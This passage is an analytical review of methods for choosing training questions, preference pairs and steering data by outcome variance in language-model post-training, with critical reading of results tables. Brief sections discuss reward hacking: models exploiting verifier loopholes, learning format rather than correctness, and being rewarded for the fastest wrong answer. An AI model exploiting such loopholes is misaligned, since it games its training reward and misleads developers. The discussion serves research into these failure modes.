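Choosing examples by disagreement beat choosing them at random by an average of 1.5 points on the first model and 3.1 on the second. On the second model, replacing the standard examples with random ones added 3.9 points, so choosing by disagreement accounts for less than half of the total gain over the standard examples.

The disagreement score fails when few answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, nine "yes" answers and one "no" give h = 2, and so does an even split. Entropy is 0.33 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Diao and colleagues therefore also considered answer frequencies on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

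Choosing questions by the variance of the model's numerical answers gave 75.2% accuracy on GSM8K, worse than choosing them at random. Variance depends on how far apart the numbers are, so one extreme answer can outweigh several plausible ones. Asking the model how confident it was also worked badly, which Diao and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

Diao and colleagues also tested whether one model could choose examples for another. On GSM8K, text-davinci-003 scored 61.7% with the standard examples, 65.6% with examples chosen by code-davinci-002 and 67.2% with examples it chose itself. They conclude that the uncertainty comes from the task. But text-davinci-003's own choices also did better than code-davinci-002's on the two other tasks tested, which suggests that some of the uncertainty is specific to the model.

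### CONST

Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Lottery*, use disagreement to choose questions for GRPO training, with a budget of only four or eight labels. Their method, CONST, has five steps:

1. The model writes one response to each question. CONST cuts the reasoning at 20 evenly spaced points and makes the model answer immediately from each one. If the answer keeps changing, the question probably requires complex reasoning.
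2. The model writes 20 independent responses, which brings the total to 40 answers.
3. A statistical technique called conformal prediction reduces these to a set of plausible answers.
4. CONST sorts the questions into clusters with similar text, one for each label in the budget, and picks the question with the largest set of plausible answers from each cluster.
5. People answer the chosen questions, and GRPO trains the model on those alone.

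Conformal prediction builds sets that contain the correct answer with a chosen probability, here 90%. It needs some labelled questions for calibration. For each of these, CONST measures what share of the model's 40 answers was correct, then sets a threshold that 90% of the questions meet. (The full score also includes an entropy term, but it shifts the threshold by less than one answer in 40.)

Suppose the threshold is 10% and the model answers a question 40 times. If it gives one answer 16 times, another 10 times, a third 8 times and six others once each, the set contains the first three. If all 40 answers differ, the set is empty. CONST can therefore ignore the scattered guesses that would put a question at the top of Active-Prompt's ranking. This stops working if none of the sampled answers is correct for more than about 10% of the calibration questions. The threshold then admits every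 answer, so the size of the set is the number of distinct answers.

Ignoring scattered guesses makes sense for GRPO, because outcome variance depends only on the share of correct responses. An even split between two answers gives an outcome variance of 0.25 if either is correct, but eight equally common answers give at most 0.11.

Xiao and colleagues chose from a pool of 2,048 maths questions, so eight labels cover 0.4% of it. The table shows average accuracy on four maths benchmarks. BADGE and CEC are active-learning methods that combine uncertainty with diversity.

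| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 28.2% | 24.8% | 52.1% |
| 8 random | 22.3% | 46.1% | 41.1% | 53.5% |
| 8 by answer entropy | 21.8% | 45.6% | 38.2% | 53.4% |
| 8 by BADGE | 23.7% | 43.8% | 40.5% | 53.3% |
| 8 by CEC | 24.4% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 53.7% |
| 8 by CONST | 28.3% | 48.1% | 43.8% | 54.9% |
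| All 2,048 | 28.0% | 49.2% | 44.4% | 55.0% |

CONST came within about one percentage point of full-data accuracy on every model, which supports the claim of near-equal performance with under 0.5% of the labels. But the 0.5% excludes another 1,024 labelled questions used for calibration. These can come from an existing dataset, as accuracy fell only slightly when Xiao and colleagues calibrated on maths questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

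Choosing questions at random also produced much of the gain. On the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, eight random questions gave more than 80% of the improvement from the full set. CONST's lead over random selection is a better measure of its value. Averaged over three repetitions, that lead was 6.0 points on the Llama model and between 1.4 and 2.7 points on the others.

Answer entropy alone did worse than random selection on all four models with eight labels. With four labels, it beat random selection on two models, by 8.0 points on one of them. Disagreement by itself was therefore an unreliable guide, and the ablations on the Llama model show how much the rest of CONST contributes:

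| Version, with eight labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full CONST | 28.3% |
| Two questions from each of four clusters | 27.6% |
| No answers from truncated reasoning | 26.4% |
| No clusters | 25.5% |
| Highest entropy in each cluster | 23.3% |
| No answers from independent responses | 23.0% |
| Random question in each cluster | 23.0% |

With the same clusters, entropy was barely better than random choice, and the size of the plausible set beat it by 5.0 points. The independent responses mattered more than the truncated reasoning. These ablations cover only the model on which CONST had its largest lead, so the components may matter less for other models.

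### Letting consistent answers label themselves

CONST discards the questions that nobody labels. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) use many of them alongside the labeled ones, assuming that an answer the model gives consistently is probably right. Their method, CoAct, samples eight responses to each question and builds preference pairs for DPO, with a response that gives the most common answer as the chosen one and a response that gives the least common answer as the rejected one.

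If the most common answer appears often enough, the pair can go into training without a check. In tests, the best cutoff was four or five of the eight responses. Pairs below the cutoff may go to an oracle, a trusted source of labels, and CoAct sends the least consistent ones first. The oracle reverses a pair if the wrong response was marked as better, but it can't fix a pair in which both answers are wrong.

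The main weakness of this approach is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. CoAct therefore uses part of the oracle's budget to check consistent answers too. It compares the model's internal activations on each question with those on questions where the oracle has already confirmed the model's preferred answer, then sends the oracle the questions furthest from any confirmed one. By the fourth round of training, 83% to 87% of the pairs selected this way were wrong, depending on the dataset, compared with 70% to 74% when the least consistent pairs were selected from the same group. Any wrong pairs that the check doesn't select still go into training.

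Xu, Parmar and colleagues also prove that N unchecked labels with error rate ε are as useful as N(1 − 2ε)² oracle labels. For example, 1,000 labels with 20% errors are as useful as 360 correct ones, and labels that are wrong half the time don't help at all. The proof assumes that errors are random, but consistent mistakes push the model in the same wrong direction each time. The theorem therefore overstates the value of labels with consistent mistakes, which are the errors that matter most here.

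The experiments used 300 oracle labels in each of four rounds. The oracle was GPT-5 with access to reference answers, so the results don't directly measure how the method works with human labelers. WebInstruct here is a set of physics questions. The best baseline in each column is the best of four other ways to choose pairs for the oracle to label, including random choice.

| Final accuracy | Llama3-8B: GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct | Qwen3-4B: GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
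|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 93.6% | 70.9% | 44.1% |
| Best baseline | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% | 94.6% | 70.9% | 52.5% |
| CoAct | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% | 94.8% | 75.7% | 54.0% |

CoAct scored highest in every column, but its lead over the best baseline ranged from 0.3 to 4.8 points, not the 4 to 8 reported in the paper's text.

That lead comes from additional training data, not from better choices of what to label. CoAct trains on unchecked pairs and on new questions the model writes, which are similar to those it answered correctly. With neither addition, its accuracy on Llama3-8B was 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct, below the best baseline on all three. Adding only the unchecked pairs raised GSM8K accuracy to 41.2%. Labelling randomly chosen examples might have done nearly as well with the same additions, but nobody tested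 this.

The baselines provide better evidence about selection because they differ only in which pairs the oracle labels. One baseline, which combines entropy with uncertainty about which response is better, beat random choice in five of the six comparisons and averaged 3.3 points higher across all six. Its largest gain was 8.4 points, on WebInstruct with Qwen3-4B.

### Which preferences should people judge?

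In *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study how to choose pairs of responses for people to compare when training a reward model. They aim to predict the preferred response in every pair with as few labels as possible.

At each step, the reward model estimates the difference in reward between two responses, with a confidence interval around it. If the interval excludes zero, the model already knows which response is better, even if it is unsure by how much. Zhao and Jun's practical method therefore picks the pair with the largest value of

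D − |Δ|,

where Δ is the estimated difference and D is half the width of the interval. Consider three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated difference Δ | Half-width D | D − \|Δ\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Selecting the widest interval would choose A, although its sign is already clear. Uncertainty sampling would choose C, which has the smallest estimated difference. Zhao and Jun's method chooses B, where it is unclear which response is better and the model has more left to learn.

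BALD leads to a similar compromise. If p is the predicted probability that the first response wins and s is the model's uncertainty about the reward difference (as a standard deviation), the BALD score is approximately ½s²p(1 − p) when s is small. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for close pairs, just as outcome variance is largest for prompts of medium difficulty, but a close pair is worth labelling only if s is also large.

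Zhao and Jun prove that their method can take far fewer labels than choosing the widest interval. In one example, d unrelated pairs all have a reward difference of 1, except for one with a small difference ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, choosing the widest interval takes d/ε² labels, while their method takes d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 compared with 200. Choosing the widest interval takes more because it spreads labels almost evenly over all the pairs, when only the pair with the small difference needs many.

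One experiment tested the method on real human preferences from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. A frozen 2-billion-parameter model turned each response into a list of numbers, and only the linear reward model that used those numbers was trained. Over 50 runs, the method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random querying and four active-learning methods, though uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to its accuracy. The resulting reward model was also better at picking the best of eight responses, as judged by two larger reward models, but some of the confidence intervals for this advantage included zero.

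A related algorithm from the same paper did best on synthetic data, where uncertainty sampling did worst. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on 40 close pairs that all tested nearly the same thing and learned little about the other 60.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selects the opposite kind of pair, those with a large predicted gap in quality, and reports results as good as or better than those of fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels. PVar also favours prompts whose responses differ clearly in reward. The recommendations probably differ because the goals do. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ranked pair equally, so close pairs matter as much as clear ones. A model that learns directly from preference pairs may benefit more from clear examples of good and bad responses, and misjudging a near-tie does it little harm.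 Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.

When the language model learns directly from the labels, active selection can do worse than random selection. In the online DPO experiments by Oh and colleagues, which used GPT-5-mini to judge harmlessness and three seeds per setting, random selection produced higher win rates on all three models, including 85% compared with 66% on Qwen3-1.7B. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection. One reason it did badly may be that its rule starts with the entropy of whole responses, which rises when the model varies its wording as well as when it is unsure what to say.

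Active selection did make training more stable in some runs. When a small, weak reward model provided the labels, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.4 points on general benchmarks with random selection, but only 0.4 with active selection. The 12.4-point average was so large because the model collapsed on some seeds. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, neither method caused such a loss.

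## Can mixed outcomes supply data for steering a model without retraining?

The correct and incorrect responses in a mixed group can also provide the data for a steering vector. Activation steering adds this vector to the model's activations (the numbers that represent each token at each layer) without changing the model's parameters.

### The difference between two averages

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a standard method, starts from questions that each have two answers. One answer, y₊, shows the desired behaviour and the other, y₋, doesn't. To steer towards honesty, for example, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, suggest pairing the question of whether the sky is often blue with "Yes" and "No". The model reads the question with each answer attached, and an engineer records the activations a(x, y) at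 the answer token in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference over N questions:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ₊) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ₋)].

When the model answers a new question, the software replaces each activation h in that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The subtraction that produced v cancels anything the two answers share, such as the topic, but leaves in differences other than correctness. For example, if the correct answers in a dataset tend to be longer, v will partly encode length.

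The answers usually come from a dataset, so the model reads text it might never have written, whereas it continues its own text when it answers a new question. *ROAST* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared average activations in the two situations on 64 GSM8K problems and found that they pointed in noticeably different directions, especially in early and middle layers. A dataset's wrong answers may also lack the mistakes the model makes. In one example from the paper, a man with $1,000 in $20 bills loses ten bills, and the unsteered model subtracts $10 instead of $200.

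In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tested a vector that points from a model's own answers towards the dataset's reference answers. Adding the vector while a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered GSM8K questions didn't help, but using it during finetuning raised accuracy from 59.1% to 64.1%. The vector contrasts two sources of text rather than right and wrong answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about CAA.

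### ROAST

ROAST builds the vector from the model's own successes and failures:

1. The model samples 64 responses to each of 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen training questions, or eight responses on tasks that need longer answers.
2. A verifier sorts the responses into correct and incorrect.
3. For each question, ROAST averages the activations at the final token of the correct responses and subtracts the same average for the incorrect ones.
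4. It rescales each question's difference to length 1.
5. It averages these differences over the questions and rescales the result to length 1.
6. When the model answers a new question, ROAST adds the vector as the model generates its first token. It does this in every layer, with a separate vector for each, and uses a strength tuned on held-out questions.

A group of responses that are all correct or all wrong offers no contrast. ROAST drops a question if every response is correct. If every response is wrong, the published algorithm uses the reference answer as the correct example and gives it a separate weight, so on the hardest questions the method uses text the model didn't write. The paper contradicts this elsewhere, saying that reference answers serve only to check responses.

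Strong models can make too few mistakes to supply the incorrect examples. In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, a 2026 paper on steering reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking made so few mistakes on GSM8K that GPT-5 wrote 200 more incorrect examples.

### A hidden preference for high variance

A simpler method would pair every correct response with every incorrect one and average the differences over all pairs from all questions. If k of G responses are correct, a question supplies k(G − k) pairs, and their differences add up to

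k(G − k)(h̄₊ − h̄₋),

where h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the average activations of its correct and incorrect responses. With m = k/G, the factor k(G − k) equals G²m(1 − m). Pooling the pairs therefore weights each question by its estimated outcome variance. With 64 responses, a question with 32 correct supplies 1,024 pairs, and one with two correct supplies 124. The expression has the same form as the Dr. GRPO update, with activations in place of log-probability gradients.

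Step 4 removes this weight, a rule that Su and colleagues call "one question, one vote". It also stops questions with unusually large activations from dominating the average.

Weighting questions equally gives noisy estimates as much influence as precise ones, and an average over two correct responses is much noisier than one over 32. If individual activations all have the same variance, the variance of h̄₊ − h̄₋ is proportional to 1/k + 1/(G − k), which is G/(k(G − k)). If every question shares the same direction, pooling is better because it weights each estimate by its number of correct–incorrect pairs, k(G − k). This is proportional to the inverse of the variance, which is the least noisy weighting. Equal weights make more sense if questions differ and the vector should represent all of them.

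Su and colleagues tested both versions. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks covering sentiment, general knowledge, truthfulness and language understanding. SADI is an earlier steering method that rescales selected activations.

| Method | Examples | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 46.01% | 67.35% | 45.30% |
| Examples placed in the prompt | 100 | 49.36% | 70.06% | 47.28% |
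| CAA | 100 | 44.27% | 61.64% | 46.91% |
| SADI | 100 | 40.54% | 66.12% | 42.81% |
| ROAST, equal votes | 100 | 50.03% | 68.78% | 47.26% |
| ROAST, pooled | 100 | 49.22% | 69.48% | 46.86% |
| ROAST, equal votes | 1,000 | 49.11% | 70.22% | 47.82% |
| ROAST, pooled | 1,000 | 48.52% | 69.33% | 48.09% |

Weighting questions by outcome variance made little difference compared with giving them equal votes. Equal votes scored higher in four of the six comparisons, with an average lead of 0.3 points across all six. That lead is fragile. On Qwen3-8B, equal votes scored lower with 100 examples and higher with 1,000, almost entirely because of SST5, a five-way sentiment task on which they went from 4.7 points behind to 4.7 points ahead. On the other five tasks, the two versions differed by an average of about 0.1 points.

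### How much ROAST gains

With equal votes, ROAST beat the unsteered models by 1.4 to 4.0 points. It did about as well as putting 100 examples in the prompt, without the added prompt length. The largest gains were on individual tasks. Qwen3-0.6B rose from 48.9% to 58.5% on GSM8K, and GLM4-32B rose from 57.4% to 69.5% on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. The main results use only two random seeds. The 58.5% score on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across them, and SADI reached 56.3% on the same test.

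ROAST's measured lead over CAA probably overstates how much better it is. CAA lowered Qwen3-0.6B's TruthfulQA score from 48.8% to 35.2%, but the steering strengths available for tuning included 0.001, which should have left the model almost unchanged, so effective tuning would have avoided most of that loss.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence for using the model's own responses. On SST2, a two-way sentiment task, Qwen3-0.6B scored 78.8% without steering, 78.5% with a vector from dataset answers, and 82.7% with a vector from its own responses. Rescaling raised the last score to 85.2%.

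None of these experiments selects questions by variance. To isolate the effect of variance, researchers would need to compare a vector built from high-variance questions with one built from low-variance questions, using the model's own responses for both. Repeating the test with another model's responses to the same questions would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of which model wrote the responses.

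### Where to read the activations

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the source of the activations. They steered three models towards styles, topics, refusals and nonsense answers. The average success rate was 47.6% with activations from the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour, and 24.8% with activations from the last token of a completed answer, the position ROAST uses.

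ROAST can't use activations from before the first token of the response, because all responses to a question share the same text up to that point. Their activations are therefore identical, and subtracting one average from the other gives zero. Su and colleagues found that using activations from the first token of the response left SST2 accuracy at 78.8%, the same as without steering, while using the final token raised it to 85.2%.

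*COMPASS* (2026) reads activations before the answer and subtracts their average for problems the model got wrong from their average for problems it got right. Because this compares different problems, it doesn't require mixed outcomes on any single one, but the resulting direction may encode what makes a problem easy as well as what makes an attempt succeed.

### Why steering can fail

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested CAA on 36 multiple-choice datasets with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, though this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering worked best where the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions.

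ROAST could measure this agreement without extra computation by recording the length of the average in step 5 before rescaling hides it. That length is near 1 if the questions give similar directions, but only about 0.1 if 100 questions give unrelated ones.

More data makes the vector more stable but can't create agreement between examples. A longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), found that about 150 examples produced nearly the same vector as 500 for most datasets, including some on which steering worked badly.

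The distance between positive and negative examples is a less certain guide to whether steering will work. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the two sets were well separated relative to the spread within each. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used a measure of separation that does not account for this spread and found no relationship with success across 50 behaviours (r = −0.045).

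Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to ROAST with robots in *RoboIRS*. They chose 15 simulated tasks that a robot completed between roughly 10% and 85% of the time, so that each would supply both successes and failures. They trained a simple classifier on up to ten of each to tell them apart, and used its weights as the steering vector. This raised the average success rate from 44.4% to 66.2%. Steering with the difference between the averages for successes and failures gave 62.6%, and a random direction gave 44.0%.

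Within that range, outcome variance didn't predict which tasks would benefit. The correlation between p(1 − p) before steering and the gain in success rate, calculated from the published results, is about −0.06. Fifteen tasks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the selection had already removed the tasks with the lowest variance.

On six of the 15 tasks, Lei and colleagues got better results by adding the classifier's weights than by subtracting them, even though the weights point towards failure. On one of these tasks, putting milk in a basket, adding them raised success from 19.3% to 72.7%. Activations that predict failure don't necessarily cause it, so the direction needs testing on the task itself.

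In *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering*, Attarian, Ruan and colleagues (2026) steered robots with a critic, a second network that predicts success and adjusts the robot's actions. The critic worked particularly well when trained on the robot's own attempts, but it could also learn from another policy's. The importance of failures was clearer, since steering beat supervised finetuning only when the data included them.

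A direction that only predicts success can still help in training. Chen and colleagues used a correct-minus-incorrect direction to rank the wrong responses in GRPO groups, including groups where every response was wrong. Across three models and two maths datasets, accuracy was 0.3 to 2.7 points higher than with plain GRPO. The gain may not come from the all-wrong groups, because the method also ranked wrong responses in mixed groups.

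### Choosing questions to improve a system prompt

Developers can also change a model's behaviour with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every question. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one model to write system prompts for a second model, whose parameters stay fixed. The first model's reward for each prompt is the second model's accuracy with it.

Here, ordinary outcome variance is noise. Suppose N system prompts give success rates p₁, …, p_N on one question, with average p̄, and the model answers M times with each. The expected variance of the measured accuracies is

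((N − 1)/N²) Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) Σ (pₙ − p̄)².

The first term comes from chance differences between responses and shrinks as M grows. The second comes from real differences between system prompts, which are what the training needs to detect. With 16 system prompts and one response each:

| Success rates | Variance from responses | Variance among system prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 with all 16 | 0.234 | 0 | 0.234 |
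| 0.2 with eight, 0.8 with eight | 0.150 | 0.090 | 0.240 |

The two questions have almost the same total variance, but only the second can show which system prompt is better. Choosing by p(1 − p) would favour the first. The p1 method therefore samples many responses, subtracts the estimated response variance from the total and keeps the few questions, usually two, with the most variance left.

Gao and colleagues use few questions because different system prompts can work best on different questions, and averaging over many questions hides the differences between prompts. On AIME 2024, adding questions reduced the variance among system prompts faster than it reduced the noise. By their formula, this falling ratio of variance to noise implies that prompts that do relatively well on one question tend to do relatively badly on others. On IFBench, which tests precise instruction following, the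 ratio stayed constant, which implies that a prompt's relative performance on one question is unrelated, on average, to its relative performance on others. Gao and colleagues instead take the constant ratio as a sign that the same prompts work best across IFBench questions, but by their formula that would make the ratio rise.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on later competitions after training on AIME 2024 questions:

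| Training questions | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 54.4% |
| All 30 | 47.2% | 54.6% |
| Highest-scoring four | 48.2% | 55.7% |
| One top-ranked pair | 54.0% | 62.2% |
| Another top-ranked pair | 50.1% | 57.2% |
| One top-ranked question | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Another top-ranked question | 45.0% | 51.3% |

The best pair gained seven points on AIME 2025, while the full set gained almost nothing with a similar number of responses per system prompt. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair gained only 1.3 points. The comparison did not include randomly chosen pairs, so part of the benefit could come from using fewer questions with more responses each. The four-point gap between the two top-ranked pairs suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of pair.

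On IFBench, training on fewer questions produced smaller gains. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 35.0% before training, 39.5% after training on all 64 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 35.4% with one. The reward on the training questions rose most with a single question, so the system prompt had become specialised to that question.

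## When does variance reflect something other than a chance to learn?

When Gao and colleagues chose questions for improving a system prompt, the ordinary spread between responses was noise. This spread can also mislead in reinforcement learning. High variance helps only if the measured success rate is accurate and the correct responses differ from the incorrect ones in a way worth learning. Scoring errors and small samples distort the measured rate. Lucky guesses and verifier loopholes produce real variance, but training on it may teach nothing useful.

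### Scoring errors

A checker produces a false positive when it marks an incorrect response correct, and a false negative when it marks a correct response incorrect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones.

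Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the verifier then marks a response correct with probability

q = a + (1 − a − b)p,

and that the variance of the scores is q(1 − q). This splits into a part due to real differences in correctness and a part due to errors:

q(1 − q) = (1 − a − b)² p(1 − p) + [(1 − p)a(1 − a) + p b(1 − b)].

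The table applies the formula to the two verifiers above and to random flips, assuming that errors are independent and equally common on every prompt:

| True success rate | Perfect verifier | 5% of scores flipped | Rule-based checker | Language-model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.120 | 0.082 | 0.237 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.242 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.136 |

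With the language-model verifier, a prompt that the model can never solve has almost as much variance as one it solves half the time.

Even rare verifier errors can make an impossible prompt look promising. If the verifier flips 5% of scores, 34% of the prompt's groups of eight contain both passes and failures. A prompt that the model solves 5% of the time has the same share of mixed groups under a perfect verifier. More samples scored by the same verifier can't separate the two, but their average gradients differ. Training on noisy scores follows (1 − a − b)∇p on average, where p is the model's chance of solving the prompt and a and b are the verifier's two error rates. This average is zero for the impossible prompt, but each mixed group still moves the model in a random direction, as with the coin-tossing verifier.

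Random errors in scoring don't necessarily change how prompts rank by variance. If a share ε of scores is flipped at random on every prompt, the variance becomes (1 − 2ε)²p(1 − p) + ε(1 − ε), which leaves the prompts in the same order, given enough samples. Flips do more harm to a filter that only removes unanimous groups. Suppose the model can never solve half the prompts in a pool and solves the others half the time. With a perfect verifier, the filter removes every impossible prompt, but if 5% of scores are flipped, impossible prompts make up 25% of the groups that remain. Rankings become misleading when error rates differ between prompts, because prompts with unreliable verifiers then rank too high.

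### Errors that a whole group shares

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but responses to one prompt often share a format, so a checker may misgrade them all in the same way. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the checker looks for an exact text match. If the model always writes 0.5, all its correct responses score zero and the prompt looks impossible. If it writes 0.5 half the time and 1/2 otherwise, the variance is 0.25 even though every response is correct, and training on the prompt teaches the model to write fractions.

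Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this dependence in 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to maths problems. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. By a formula from survey statistics, eight responses then carry as much information about the error rate as

8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones. The correlation was near zero for answers with units written as text, but above 0.65 for intervals and square roots. Xin notes that some of it may come from prompt difficulty, since a prompt with many errors in one response tends to have many in the others.

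Independent errors create false variance within a group, whereas shared errors tend to hide or reverse the real signal. At the same overall error rate, a correlation of 0.53 leaves only 47% of the within-group error variance that independent errors would produce. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) analyses the extreme case, in which an error flips every score in a group. If three of eight responses are correct, the flipped scores mark the other five as correct, so the variance stays at 0.234 but every advantage changes sign. If this happens to a share ε of groups, the average advantage is (1 − 2ε) times its true value, which has the correct sign when ε is below 0.5. If the shared error instead marks only the correct responses as wrong, every response in a mixed group gets the same score and the signal disappears.

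Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by training Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. With a 10% error rate, the final validation score was 88.3% when errors flipped the results for whole groups, close to the 88.4% reached without errors. The score was 86.3% when errors flipped all the results for individual responses, and 85.2% when they flipped individual test results. The last two figures come from two training runs each, so the gap is only suggestive.

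### Guessing

Even with a perfect verifier, lucky guesses can produce high outcome variance. If a model guesses at random on a question with four options, its success rate is 0.25 and its outcome variance is 0.1875, which is 75% of the maximum. About 90% of groups of eight sampled responses will contain both correct and incorrect answers. On a true-or-false question, random guessing gives the maximum variance of 0.25.

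Unlike random scoring errors, guesses on a multiple-choice question produce a consistent gradient, because every correct response gives the same option. Training can raise the success rate by making that option more likely, so the model learns the answer to one question without learning how to work it out. Open-ended questions are less vulnerable to blind guessing, but a model can still reach the right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it.

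Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found signs that variance can reflect something other than a chance to learn. They trained models on eight maths problems, choosing ones that each model had solved between one and 15 times in 16 attempts, so all eight had mixed outcomes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, by which point its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen 10.8 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170 steps and gained 32.1 points. Another language model judged that the reasoning in correct responses supported the answer much less often for Llama than for Qwen. The Qwen model had no instruction tuning, so part of its larger gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Still, Llama's rapid progress on the mixed-outcome problems was a poor guide to how much it improved on other problems.

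### Small samples and old estimates

If a model solves a prompt 90% of the time, a sample of eight responses has a 19% chance of containing between two and six correct ones, which would make the prompt look moderately difficult. When such easy prompts are common, they can make up a large share of the prompts selected. Suppose 80% of the prompts in a pool have a success rate of 90% and the rest have a rate of 50%. If a trainer keeps the prompts with two to six correct responses, 45% of those kept will be easy prompts with unlucky samples. With 16 responses and the equivalent limits of four to 12, the share falls to 22%.

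*MaPP* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes this uncertainty into account. Its method uses a probability distribution for each prompt's success rate and averages the chance of a mixed group over that distribution. A prompt with no history and one with four correct responses out of eight both have an estimated success rate of 0.5, which would imply a 99.2% chance that a group of eight is mixed. If all success rates are equally likely at the start, averaging gives 78% for the prompt with no history and 96% for the other. The trainer picks prompts at random in proportion to these averages, so it still tries some with little or no history.

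The experiments don't show that this caution improves selection by itself. On Qwen3-4B, it raised the average on two maths benchmarks from 58.8% with GRPO to 62.1%, but the history-based method MoPPS reached 63.2%. Ren and colleagues' selection method scored higher than MoPPS, 65.2% to 64.3%, when both also averaged each response's advantage over the groups that could have been drawn with it.

An accurate estimate also goes out of date. If a prompt's success rate has risen from 0.5 to 0.95 since the last measurement, its outcome variance has fallen from 0.25 to 0.048, and the chance that a group of eight responses includes both successes and failures has fallen from 99% to 34%. A trainer using the old variance would still rank the prompt near the top.

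Discarding old results quickly keeps estimates current but bases each one on fewer responses. Ren and colleagues multiply a prompt's earlier counts by a factor λ whenever new results arrive. On the number puzzle Countdown, the average score was 74.9% with λ = 0 (keeping only the latest group), 79.5% with 0.5, 75.2% with 0.9 and 78.3% with 1 (keeping everything). They attribute the low score at 0.9 to stale observations, but if that were the reason, keeping everything should have scored even lower. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, and λ affects the advantages as well as the choice of prompts.

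### Variance in the wrong quantity

Many rewards combine correctness with other criteria, such as format, length or speed. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the right format earns 0.5. If a model never solves a prompt but uses the right format half the time, the variance of its reward is 0.0625. If it always uses the right format on another prompt and solves it 5% of the time, the variance is only 0.0475. Ranking the two prompts by the variance of total reward would therefore put the one the model never solves first.

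Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested the extreme case by rewarding only format. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on grade-school maths problems until 97% of its responses had the required format. In two runs, its accuracy rose by only 30% and 16% as much as it did with a reward for correct answers. Variance in the format reward had identified prompts the model could learn from, but what it learned was mostly format.

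In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used rewards for accuracy and speed to train diffusion language models, which generate several tokens at once. If every response to a prompt is wrong, the correctness scores are identical but the speeds usually differ, so GRPO would reward the fastest wrong answer. Their filter keeps a prompt only if its responses differ in speed and at least one is correct. Accuracy on GSM8K was 90.3% with the filter and 87.2% without it. The comparison removes both conditions together, so it doesn't show how much requiring a correct response contributed.

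A length limit can also create variance by cutting off some responses that would have been correct. The variance then partly reflects response length, and training may teach the model to write shorter responses.

### Exploits and leaky tests

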